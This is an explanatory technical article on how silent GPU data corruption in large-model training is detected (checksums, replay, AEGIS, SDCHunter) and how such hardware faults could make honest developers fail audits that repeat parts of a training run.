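The left side multiplies A by B and then adds up the rows of the product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by the resulting column. Take two small matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

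A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]  AB = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of AB add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column gives the same totals:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

Suppose a flipped mantissa bit turns the 50 into 54. The second row of the product now adds up to 97, but the other calculation still gives 93, which shows that the row contains an error of 4. The second column likewise adds up to 76 instead of 72, so the wrong number is where that row and column meet.

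The test takes little computation because multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while multiplying A by a single column takes n². For n = 4,096, the test needs about one four-thousandth as many multiplications, plus some additions. It can miss errors that cancel out, such as +4 and −4 in the same row. It also cannot detect an error that was in A before the multiplication, since both calculations use the same wrong A.

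### Why rounding hides the errors

Rounding usually keeps the two totals from matching exactly, so the test has to allow for some difference. In bfloat16, the difference from rounding can be larger than the error the test is meant to catch.

In a row of 4,096 results, each about 50, rounding to bfloat16 changes each result by up to 0.125, because bfloat16 numbers of that size are 0.25 apart. If the rounding errors are random, they typically add up to about 4.6 over the whole row, so a hardware error of 4 is no larger than the mismatch that rounding normally causes.

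*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports a disappointing trial of the checksum test on real defective machines. The researchers used 32-bit arithmetic to reduce the rounding problem, yet the test frequently flagged errors on only one machine and found few or none on the others. It reported an error if the mismatch exceeded

k · u · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖

where k is the number of products added up for each result, u is the relative precision of the number format, and ‖A‖ is the largest row total in A, ignoring minus signs.

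This limit is very generous because it allows for the worst possible rounding. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices whose entries are all 1 or −1 at random, the limit is 8,192, while a typical entry of the product is only about 64, so an error more than 100 times larger than a typical result could pass. The formula also assumes that k · u is at most 0.01. With k at 4,096, k · u is 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16, so the formula does not apply in bfloat16. When the researchers tried the test in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

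The researchers suggest two further reasons for the failure. Some errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication, and the checks may have made errors rarer by leaving the accelerators less busy. The second effect seems real. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after every part of a layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They conclude that repeating calculations may be the most reliable way to detect corruption.

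### How AEGIS senses a possible error

AEGIS, the ByteDance system, makes the checksum test usable by adding up the results before the chip rounds them. A GPU's matrix circuits multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in 32-bit form, and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Near 50, 32-bit numbers are 65,536 times closer together than bfloat16 numbers, so an error of 4 is easy to detect.

Lei and colleagues measured the difference by injecting errors of various sizes, scaled to the typical mismatch that rounding causes in 32-bit totals for the same operation. The test caught 98% of errors equal to that mismatch with 32-bit totals, but none with bfloat16 totals. With bfloat16 totals, it caught all the errors only when they were 10,000 times larger. In production, too, every error the checksum method confirmed came from 32-bit totals.

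AEGIS also replaces the worst-case limit with one based on recent mismatches, which change slowly during normal training. It then handles a suspicious multiplication in four steps:

1. The GPU saves the row of A with the largest mismatch and the matching row of the result. It usually does not need to copy B, because B contains model weights that are still in memory. AEGIS also raises its limit temporarily, for example by doubling it, so that a noisy period does not create a flood of checks.
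2. Training continues. In large jobs, different GPUs hold different layers, so each GPU regularly has to wait for results from its neighbors.
3. During one of these waits, the GPU repeats the suspicious calculation. A short period at the end of each training step is reserved for any checks left over.
4. AEGIS compares the old and new results bit by bit. It reports corruption only if they differ, and operators can then remove the GPU and return to a checkpoint.

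The exact comparison in the last step is what separates hardware errors from rounding, and it depends on deterministic training.

Attention has its own checksum. Suppose that P contains the attention weights after softmax, so that each row of P adds up to 1. In the backward pass, the gradients for the values, dV, come from the gradients for the attention output, dO:

dV = Pᵀ · dO

Every row of P adds up to 1, so all of each output gradient is divided among the values, and the column totals of dV and dO must be equal. With two tokens, P = [0.75 0.25; 0.25 0.75] and output gradients of 8 and 4, the value gradients are 7 and 5, and both pairs add up to 12. If an error changes the first 0.75 to 0.5, the value gradients become 5 and 5, which add up to 10.

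This comparison can catch errors in several calculations, because an error in the scores or in softmax usually leaves a row of weights that no longer adds up to 1. But if a query was wrong before attention began, softmax still produces weights that add up to 1, so the totals match and the comparison misses the error. Wrong queries and keys did the most lasting damage of the forward-pass faults that Xia and colleagues tested, so the multiplications that produce them need a separate check.

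### Using calculations that training already repeats

The other half of AEGIS uses computation that training already repeats. To save memory, many training programs discard activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. FlashAttention does the same with its attention scores. On healthy, deterministic hardware, the two versions are identical.

AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, because keeping both in full would use up the memory that the recomputation was meant to save. It makes each fingerprint by combining all the numbers in an array with XOR, which returns 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 XOR 0011 is 0101. The fingerprint changes if any single bit changes, but two flips in the same position of different numbers cancel out.

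AEGIS needs a fingerprint only for the last operation in a recomputed chain, since an earlier error normally carries through to the end. This method works for almost any operation, including normalization layers, which the matrix checksum can't check. It also caught the GPU whose memory flipped a single bit without triggering error correction. The forward pass had saved the correct number, but the backward pass read back a different one, so the fingerprints didn't match.

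### What AEGIS caught and missed

In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. ByteDance kept the slowdown that low by running the checksums on only a sample of operations. In tests without sampling on up to 1,024 GPUs, the average slowdown was about 1.6% when the system checked only rows, which left part of the backward pass unchecked, and about 2.4% when it checked rows and columns.

Sampling matters most for rare errors. If AEGIS checks a share s of the operations, its chance of checking at least one of a chip's k errors is

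1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With a share of 10%, it would check a single error 10% of the time, but at least one of 22 errors 90% of the time. This may help explain why the fingerprints accounted for 12 of the 18 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings for the other six. The fingerprints also covered more kinds of operation.

Lei and colleagues then tested AEGIS on eight machines that had previously shown corruption, running the training job ten times on each. AEGIS detected errors on all eight, while the vendor's offline diagnostics detected errors on two. No single check caught every machine. The result is weaker evidence than it appears because AEGIS had probably found several of these machines in the first place, so a machine whose errors it cannot detect would have been less likely to enter the test.

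AEGIS missed the GPU whose errors occurred outside the model's main layers, and it does not monitor some simple operations that handle one number at a time. Covering these would mainly require more checks of the same kind.

False alarms are rare among the confirmed reports, because AEGIS repeats a suspicious calculation before reporting it. The one false alarm that Lei and colleagues describe came from a software bug. AEGIS also issues unconfirmed warnings when one replica's checksum mismatch is far larger than most other replicas' mismatches, for example a million times larger. It issued 21 of these warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from a single suspicious GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when very large or small numbers are normal.

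### How SDCHunter finds the defective GPU

Zheng and colleagues built the diagnosis system SDCHunter to find one bad GPU among thousands without stopping the job for days. It starts after a visible problem, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash.

Checking every computation would take too long. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, comparing results after every kernel made training take nearly eight times as long. Comparing after every layer added 37% to training time, and comparing only where GPUs exchange data added 4%. SDCHunter therefore starts with the fastest comparison and runs more detailed ones only on the GPUs that fail it.

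In the first phase, SDCHunter returns to a checkpoint and splits the data-parallel replicas into two halves that process the same data, so each replica has a partner that should produce identical numbers. It computes a hash (a short code that changes when the data changes) of the values passed between groups of layers and compares the partners' hashes. The first mismatch is the most useful for locating the fault, because all-reduce soon spreads the error through the rest of that half.

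Phase one takes fewer than 100 training steps. Operators remove the suspicious replica and resume the job on the remaining machines, usually within an hour.

In the second phase, which runs away from the main job, SDCHunter repeats the problematic step on the suspected GPUs and on a healthy group, then compares hashes of all the intermediate values in order. The first difference identifies the faulty kernel and the GPU that ran it. Engineers then replay that part of the workload repeatedly to confirm the defect.

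SDCHunter found the 40 defective GPUs in production. It also identified the faulty GPU correctly in every case it detected, and it increased running time by 1.1% to 3.9% in clusters of 128 and 512 GPUs.

A replay of 100 steps seems very unlikely to reproduce an error that occurs once in 100 million replays, so engineers may have found the GPUs with such errors through longer offline tests instead.

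### When a majority cannot settle it

If two partners get different results, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. SDCHunter then runs the same calculation a third time on spare machines that engineers believe to be healthy. If two of the three results match, it treats the other as wrong.

The vote fails if every replica makes the same mistake, because all the hashes still match. Engineers who still suspect the hardware have to compare the results with those of machines known to be good, and run the vendor's diagnostics. Zheng and colleagues consider this case unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and their faults are independent. That is reasonable for ageing and manufacturing defects, but a design bug can affect every chip of the same model. Detecting such a bug may require a different type of chip, or a different method of calculation such as a checksum.

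### How Google repeats suspicious steps

Google uses a faster version of replay. On earlier large runs, finding the machine corrupting data could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have been affected. According to the *Gemini 2.5* paper, the system now repeats a step as soon as its metrics look suspicious and compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip to locate the error. Chips that begin to make intermittent errors are identified within a few minutes and removed from the job.

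Of the 0.25% of steps that the system repeated, only 6% turned out to be corrupted. This many false alarms is acceptable because repeating a step takes little compute, and tolerating them lets the system react to weaker signs of corruption. The 6% may be slightly too low, because if a chip made the same error again in the repeat, the two results would match and the system would miss the error.

A single controlling program manages all of Google's chips, which made the system fairly simple to build. The job can also continue on fewer chips after a failure, losing only tens of seconds. But unlike AEGIS, Google's system misses errors that leave the metrics looking normal.

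### Partial protection and full duplication

Three research systems take different approaches to how much of a training step to check. The cheapest, by Altenbernd and colleagues, looks only for errors large enough to harm the model. After each step, it measures the typical size of the weight updates in each part of the model and takes the largest. It then compares this with the previous step's value. With μ as the average change during the early part of training, the detector raises an alarm if

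change in update size > μ / (0.05 · √(rise in gradient norm))

If the gradient norm rises by 1, the change in update size must be more than 20 times the average to trigger an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always triggers an alarm. After any alarm, the software repeats the step.

This added about 1% to the training time. In the 10,000-step runs with many injected faults, it brought the final loss back to the fault-free value for all three model sizes. The detector ignores smaller errors, which may still change the weights.

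TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, protects each part of the training step differently. It calculates queries and keys twice, because softmax hides errors in them. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much certain layers change the overall size of the activations. Replicas with the same weights should show similar changes, so TrainSDC repeats the step if one replica differs far more than usual from the others. In the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ so that bit flips do less damage, but it does not look for errors.

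TrainSDC caught every fault injected directly into the queries and keys. Across the whole forward pass, it caught 71% of faults in a Llama model and 63% in a Qwen model. When each fault corrupted only ten numbers, the rates fell to 43% and 41%. Nearly 30% of the missed faults were in the attention scores and weights. These come after the queries and keys, so TrainSDC does not calculate them twice. The models still finished with almost the same loss as without faults, largely because the scaling protected the backward pass. TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

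Full duplication is the most thorough of the three. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) performs every operation twice and compares the results. Done naively, this doubles the computation. Like AEGIS, SpareTrain reduces the overhead by using activations that training already computes twice and periods when GPUs are waiting. It repeats as many of the remaining operations as possible during those periods, within the limits of available memory. Training was 3–14% slower than without protection, and throughput was 12–35% higher than with naive duplication. The tests used up to 32 GPUs, so the slowdown in a job with thousands is uncertain.

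| System | What it checks | Reported cost | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | The whole step, but only for harmful updates | About 1% | Simulated intermittent faults, switched off during the repeat |
| TrainSDC | Queries and keys exactly, the rest of the forward pass approximately | 1.65% for Llama, 6.76% for Qwen | Simulated transient faults |
| AEGIS | Matrix multiplication, attention and recomputed layers, partly by sampling | 0.86% in production | Real defects, if the error differs between repeats |
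| SpareTrain | Every operation | 3–14% | Any fault whose error differs between repeats |

The slowdowns are not strictly comparable, because they come from different models and hardware. When Xia and colleagues ran a version of the detector by Altenbernd and colleagues, it slowed training by 11–12% rather than 1%. It also did little against small faults. With ten wrong numbers per fault, the Llama model's final loss rose by 0.011 with the detector and 0.017 without it. With 100,000 wrong numbers per fault, training failed without the detector, but with it the final loss rose by only 0.005. This is expected of a detector designed for large errors, although Xia and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system.

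AEGIS has the strongest evidence for use in a large training run, since it is the only one of the four tested on real defective GPUs in production. SpareTrain would probably catch more, but even a 3% slowdown on 16,000 GPUs is equivalent to losing 480 of them. A job of that size has roughly one incident every five days, and many developers would consider that too much computing to use for catching them, particularly if most do little harm.

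### When a chip repeats its mistake

Recomputing on the same chip works well for transient faults, because the error is almost certain to be gone the second time. With a permanent fault, the chip may produce the same wrong number again, so the two results match and the system accepts the wrong result.

This affects even full duplication and can also undermine AEGIS, which apparently repeats each suspicious calculation on the GPU that first performed it. If the repeat gives the same wrong result, AEGIS would dismiss the checksum mismatch as rounding, even when the checksum had correctly detected an error. Its unconfirmed warnings offer some protection, since they come from comparing different replicas.

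Repeating a step may catch less corruption when training is deterministic. Altenbernd and colleagues expect a repeated step to give a different result on faulty hardware because the GPU's scheduling varies, so the same numbers may go through a different circuit. But ByteDance's deterministic settings fix which execution unit handles which rows in some kernels, so the same numbers would go through the same defective circuit each time.

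Real defects often produce errors irregular enough that repeating the computation exposes them, as was true of every incident that Lei and colleagues observed. This evidence is biased because a GPU that always made the same error would have been harder for AEGIS to detect. Stress tests before training should remove many such GPUs, since comparing results with a known answer easily reveals a consistent error if the test uses the right inputs.

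Repeating a step cannot repair the damage if the error returns. Altenbernd and colleagues switched off their simulated faults during the repeat, so their results show how well recovery works when the second attempt has no faults. If the fault is permanent, operators have to move the work to another chip.

A more reliable check would therefore use different hardware from the start. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* proposes adding one extra replica, which copies the work of a different regular replica at each step and compares gradients before all-reduce. In a job with 128 replicas, this would need less than 1% more hardware. If the replica to copy were picked at random, it would take 128 steps on average to catch a replica that was wrong at every step, and 12,800 steps to catch one that was wrong in 1% of steps. By then, many checkpoints could contain its errors. Operators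 who already keep spare GPUs running could use them for this check without buying more.

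## Can hardware faults undermine an audit of how a model was trained?

A silent hardware error can make an honest developer fail a training audit, because an auditor who repeats the work on fault-free chips gets different numbers. At ByteDance's incident rate, an audit that repeated 100 segments of a large run would have about a 13% chance of at least one such mismatch. Further runs can usually show which result is wrong, but they often can't show whether a chip or the developer caused the error.

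### What a training audit would establish

A training audit tests whether a model came from the data, code and settings that its developer declares. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one that governments could use to enforce rules such as a limit on the computing used to train a model, or a ban on training data that contains code for cyberattacks. Countries could also use it to check one another's compliance with a treaty, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests further methods for treaties, such as using trusted AI models to search surveillance video of data centers for violations.

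Several systems from 2026 are meant for other users. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) checks whether companies that fine-tune a model for a client have skipped some of the work. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) aims to let readers of research papers confirm what a model trained on, for instance that its training data excluded the test questions. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B so that anyone could check any step of its training. All three groups tested their systems far below frontier scale. OPEN-1B trained on 48 GPUs, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3. *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), which Liu and Sharma cite, argues that developers of the largest models could use cryptographic proofs that don't reveal their secrets.

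### How an auditor repeats part of a run

Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so most proposals repeat only samples of it:

1. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and records the data, code and settings.
2. The developer hands over hashes of these records. This commits the developer to them, because changing a record later would change its hash.
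3. Only then does the auditor choose which segments to check.
4. For each segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the developer's record.

Sampling catches widespread cheating much more reliably than isolated changes. If k of a run's N steps are invalid and the auditor checks s steps at random, the chance of checking at least one invalid step is

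1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … (s factors)

Xia, Xu and Wang calculate that checking ten of 200 steps gives a 5% chance of finding an invalid step if there is only one, and a 41% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

The idea goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. One of their aims was to let developers prove that they had trained a model someone else claimed to own. A verifier repeats selected stretches of training and accepts the recorded weights W if the repeated ones, W′, are close enough:

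‖W − W′‖ < ε

The limit ε has to allow for the ordinary differences between two runs. Shavit adapted the method to a harder case, in which the developer knows the true history of the run and may spend more than the original training cost to hide it. Under Shavit's definition, a good method accepts an honest record "with high probability", so it may occasionally reject one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used a different kind of evidence in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). For a short time after a language model trains on an example, it fits that example unusually well, so its checkpoints contain traces of the data and their order. Liu and Sharma found that this method could not reliably detect extra data the developer had not declared.

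Later schemes try to make the repeated results match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava et al., 2024) has the developer train in higher precision than necessary and record how intermediate results were rounded, so that an auditor with a different GPU can round them the same way. The records take up a lot of storage, and the method does not yet cover training spread over many machines. Verde (2025), which introduced the reproducible operations used for OPEN-1B, has several providers do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they differ and repeats only that operation.

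The 2026 systems differ in what they check and what they cost:

| System | What it checks | Extra training time | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | Any step, on several kinds of hardware | 5–7 times as long | 1.6 billion weights |
| *ReplayAudit* | Selected fine-tuning steps, on matching hardware | 13–50% for a 7-billion-weight model | 14 billion weights |
| *Training Witnesses* | A fingerprint of every update and a replay of about 1% | Up to 19% | 2 billion weights |

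An auditor of OPEN-1B repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single device. Simple division suggests that a typical step would take one GPU of the same type about 22 minutes and the whole run about 3.7 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps.

### Exact results or a tolerance?

Suppose a chip makes one silent error during an honest training run. The developer records the resulting weights, error included, and training continues. An auditor who repeats that step on sound hardware gets different weights. Later steps can still pass an audit because the auditor starts from the altered weights and, as Xia, Xu and Wang point out, a step can be calculated correctly even if its starting state is corrupted.

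A training step corrupted by a hardware fault fails an audit that requires exact results. *ReplayAudit* rejects a run after any mismatch. Liu and Sharma prove that an honest run always passes their checks, but the proof assumes that every recorded update matches the declared calculation, which a corrupted update presumably would not. Their system replays steps on the developer's own accelerators during training, so an intermittent error would cause a mismatch, but an error that the chip repeated during the replay would go undetected. If the audit replayed 1% of updates, it would usually miss a single corrupted update, but it would detect at least one of 100 corrupted updates about 63% of the time, provided the errors did not recur in the replay.

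The developers of OPEN-1B could remove an error only by retraining from the corrupted step. They published a hash for every step, so every auditor who checked that step would find the same mismatch. Such an error probably did not occur, because the run used about 32,000 GPU-hours, which gives a 1.6% chance of an incident at ByteDance's rate. Donaghy and colleagues also restarted training several times and used the hashes to compare the steps they had run twice.

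A tolerance loose enough to allow ordinary rounding differences would probably also accept many hardware errors over a short segment, because in the Harvard and Amazon study of defective machines, the weights drifted at similar rates whether a machine made many errors or few. An error that caused a large loss spike could still exceed the tolerance.

*OVIG* (2026) takes this approach because exact replay is difficult in training systems built for speed. It accepts differences up to a limit set from measured normal variation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the two approaches. The client repeats parts of the work inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. Hashes must match exactly to show that the data are intact, but the computed results only need to match within a tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) also uses an anomaly-detection model to test whether a run looks genuine,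 so a silent error that left training looking normal might pass.

A tolerance may also let deliberate changes through. According to Shavit, published work has found that developers can forge records that tolerance-based schemes accept. Even a small undeclared change could matter, because a few training examples can give a model a hidden behavior. Xia, Xu and Wang chose exact matching to avoid this problem. Their deterministic set-up reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, in models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

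Deterministic training makes the choice easier because an auditor can then require exact results and investigate each mismatch as a rare event. But some honest developers with defective chips will still fail.

Whether an audit should fail a training run because of a hardware fault depends on the audit's purpose. Jia and colleagues list accidental corruption from hardware failure among the problems that proof-of-learning should catch when a developer hands out parts of a training job to other people's machines. That developer can reject wrong results whatever their cause, but a regulator deciding whether a company lied needs to know the cause.

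### How often would an honest developer fail?

Consider a segment of 100 steps, at 10 seconds a step, on 10,000 GPUs:

100 × 10 seconds × 10,000 GPUs ≈ 2,800 GPU-hours

With one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, each segment has about a 0.14% chance of containing one. Auditing 100 segments covers about 278,000 GPU-hours, so the chance that the developer's record contains at least one incident is

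1 − e^(−278,000 / 1,940,000) ≈ 13%

The auditor's machines can make errors too. If they make errors as often as the developer's machines, the chance that an audit of an honest developer finds at least one mismatch rises to about 25%. An audit of this size would take about 1.3% as much computing as Llama 3's training.

These figures assume that every incident changes the recorded weights. The 13% becomes 19% with the higher incident rate from the first half of the AEGIS deployment, and 8% with the lower rate from the second half. The true risk may be higher because AEGIS missed some errors.

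The way an auditor chooses steps can also raise the risk that an honest developer fails the audit. *ReplayAudit* ranks steps by how unusual their loss changes and weight updates are, then devotes about 80% of its checks to the top 15%. With ten checks in a 200-step run, a step in that group has about a 27% chance of selection, compared with 5% under random sampling. A hardware error that caused a loss spike would probably put its step in the group. Focusing on unusual steps makes sense for catching cheats, but it also directs the auditor toward the steps where an honest developer is most likely to fail. Developers could use the same ranking to recheck suspicious steps before committing to the record.

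An auditor could reduce false alarms by tolerating one mismatch. The next table compares the two rules for an audit of 100 segments. The first column of results assumes that the developer's and the auditor's machines fail equally often, and the others count only deliberate changes:

| Rule | Honest developer fails | Developer who altered 1% of segments fails | Developer who altered 5% of segments fails |
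|---|---|---|---|
| Reject after one mismatch | 25% | 63% | 99% |
| Reject after two mismatches | 3% | 26% | 96% |

Allowing one mismatch protects most honest developers and still catches widespread cheating. But it makes small-scale cheating much harder to catch unless the auditor checks more segments.

All of these calculations make the poor assumption that hardware errors are independent. ByteDance's 18 incidents came from only 13 GPUs, and Zheng and colleagues found that a GPU's error rate usually rises once it begins to corrupt data. One of the machines in the Harvard and Amazon study produced wrong gradients at every step. If a chip like that went undetected for 5% of a run, about five of the 100 audited segments would fail to match. An auditor who assumed independent errors would expect five or more mismatches in only about one in 80,000 audits of honest developers, and would therefore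 almost certainly accuse an honest developer.

Counting defective GPUs rather than mismatches would help if the developer had recorded which machine did which work. Five mismatches traced to one GPU are much better evidence of a hardware fault than five traced to different machines.

The auditor's errors may not be independent of the developer's. If both use the same model of chip and it has a design bug, they can get the same wrong result. The audit then passes, which is reasonable if its purpose is to test honesty, since the developer did follow the declared procedure. The same thing can happen if the auditor uses the developer's cluster and the work is assigned to the same defective GPU.

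### What can a third run settle?

When two results differ, the obvious next step is to repeat the segment on a third set of machines. With deterministic training, there are three possible outcomes:

| The third result matches | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The auditor's result | The developer's record is wrong, by accident or on purpose |
| The developer's record | The auditor's hardware made an error |
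| Neither | Several machines made errors, or something in the set-up still varies |

The third run is most convincing on a different type of hardware, which would not share a design bug. This requires software like OPEN-1B's, which gives identical results on both types. Xia, Xu and Wang also cite Hawkeye, a 2026 method that reproduces the exact results of NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. That could help an auditor check a disputed multiplication without another GPU.

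If the third result matches the developer's record, it clears the developer for that segment. If it matches the auditor's, the developer may blame a faulty chip, and the next test is to repeat the segment on the original machines. Getting the same wrong result again would strongly support the developer's explanation.

Often the error will not recur. The GPU that Lei and colleagues tested with nanoGPT may err in 2% of runs, and a chip with that error rate would pass ten repeats 82% of the time. An error caused by a particle strike will almost certainly not recur. In these cases, the third run can still show what the correct result was and how far the recorded weights differ from it, but not why they differ.

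Other tests may find a defect in one of the original chips. That would support the developer's explanation, but it would show only that the chip could have caused the error. A chip that passes the tests may still be defective.

More detailed records could narrow down the cause. If each replica stored a hash of its gradients before all-reduce, a single hardware error would usually affect only one replica's hash at first, so the auditor could repeat that replica's work instead of the whole cluster's. In a job with 100 replicas, this would cut the computation needed to investigate a disputed step by about 99%. SDCHunter's similar hashes slow training only slightly, so storing extra ones is probably practical.

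The pattern of wrong numbers might also help an auditor distinguish a hardware fault from a change in how the model was trained. A defect may leave errors at regular intervals in a matrix, whereas a different learning rate would change nearly every weight. But all-reduce and the optimizer soon spread hardware errors, so the auditor would need records from close to the original error.

### Why alarms and rollbacks belong in the record

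A fault that the developer finds and repairs during training need not make an audit fail, because the final record contains the corrected results. The remaining risk comes from errors that the developer never noticed or noticed too late to repair.

A log made at the time is better evidence for errors that remain in the record than an explanation offered after a failed audit. The log should list each alarm, the machine involved and the steps that may be affected. The developer has to commit to the log before the auditor chooses any segments. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could invent an alarm to explain whichever step failed.

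The auditor should still check the steps on the list, because exempting them would let a developer choose which parts of the run go unchecked. At ByteDance's rate, a run like Llama 3's would have about 11 incidents, so the auditor should also investigate further if the log lists hundreds of separate hardware faults.

Rollbacks need their own record because they can change the order of the data. Shavit suggests that developers commit to the training data and settings before training starts, which makes it harder to construct a false history later. A developer who skips a batch after a loss spike departs from that plan, even if the reason is legitimate.

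OPEN-1B avoided this problem by making the response to spikes part of the training procedure. If the gradient norm exceeded 5, the software skipped five updates. This happened twice, so the run skipped ten of its 80,957 updates. An auditor who follows the same rule should skip the same updates. A hardware error could still trigger the rule on the developer's machines and not on the auditor's, but the auditor could then see from the log exactly where the two runs diverged.

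### Audits that do not repeat the training

Some audits examine other evidence, such as records of the training data, and are less sensitive to hardware errors. A developer can publish hashes of the data and later show that a file was or was not in the declared set. A GPU arithmetic error does not change those hashes. The method of Choi and colleagues should also tolerate most small errors, because it looks for a general tendency to fit recent examples rather than checking exact weights. Rollbacks matter more because they can make the data actually used in training differ from the declared plan.

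Data records alone do not prove that the developer used the data as declared. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system meant to provide that proof. The developer commits to the data and the finished weights, then proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data or the weights without seeing them. A hardware error could interfere with the proof of training, but not with a later question about the data.

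Compute accounting estimates how much calculation a developer's chips have done. In Shavit's proposal, chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory and log its hash, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. In one example with ten million chips worldwide, inspectors would need to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

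Wrong arithmetic hardly affects an estimate of how long the chips ran. Repeated steps do add to the total, so a rule that limits training compute should specify whether discarded steps count. The logged hashes are more vulnerable to faults. Shavit suggests calculating them on the AI chip itself, and a silent error in that calculation would produce a hash that matches no real weights. An honest developer would then be unable to provide the data the inspector asked for. Calculating the hash twice, preferably on different processors, would reduce this risk.

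Cryptographic proofs vary in how sensitive they are to hardware faults. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of a single property, such as the finished model's performance. A proof of every step would detect a hardware error that corrupted an update, because the update would not satisfy the required equations, and the developer would have to find the error and redo the work. These proofs require a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with only ten million weights, thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

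*zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves a property of the finished model. The developer commits to the weights and proves, without revealing them, what loss they produce on a chosen set of text. An error during training does not invalidate this proof, because the proof concerns the final weights.

Ordinary tests of a finished model have the same advantage. If a hardware error made the model worse at a task or more willing to help with something dangerous, a suitable test could reveal the change even if nobody knew the cause. The machine running the test could also make an error, but it is easy to repeat the test on another machine. People can learn little from such tests about which data or procedure produced the model, so the tests cannot replace an audit of its training.

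### Do developers have to disclose hardware faults?

Some developers, including Meta and Google, have published figures on silent corruption, and K2-Horizon's team released its training logs. These reports help other engineers estimate the risk. But Meta's and Google's figures are totals that do not include the affected steps, so an auditor could not use them to explain a particular mismatch.

Even projects designed for auditing have given hardware faults little attention. Donaghy and colleagues released OPEN-1B's data, code and checkpoints, but their paper does not discuss silent corruption. The training record that Shavit defines contains data, settings and checkpoints, but no separate entry for hardware faults.

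The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not clearly require developers to report hardware faults. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training methods, the computing they used, the training time and other relevant details. The list does not include hardware faults. A regulator could perhaps treat a serious fault as a relevant detail, but the Act sets no threshold for reporting one and does not require a log of alarms or rollbacks.
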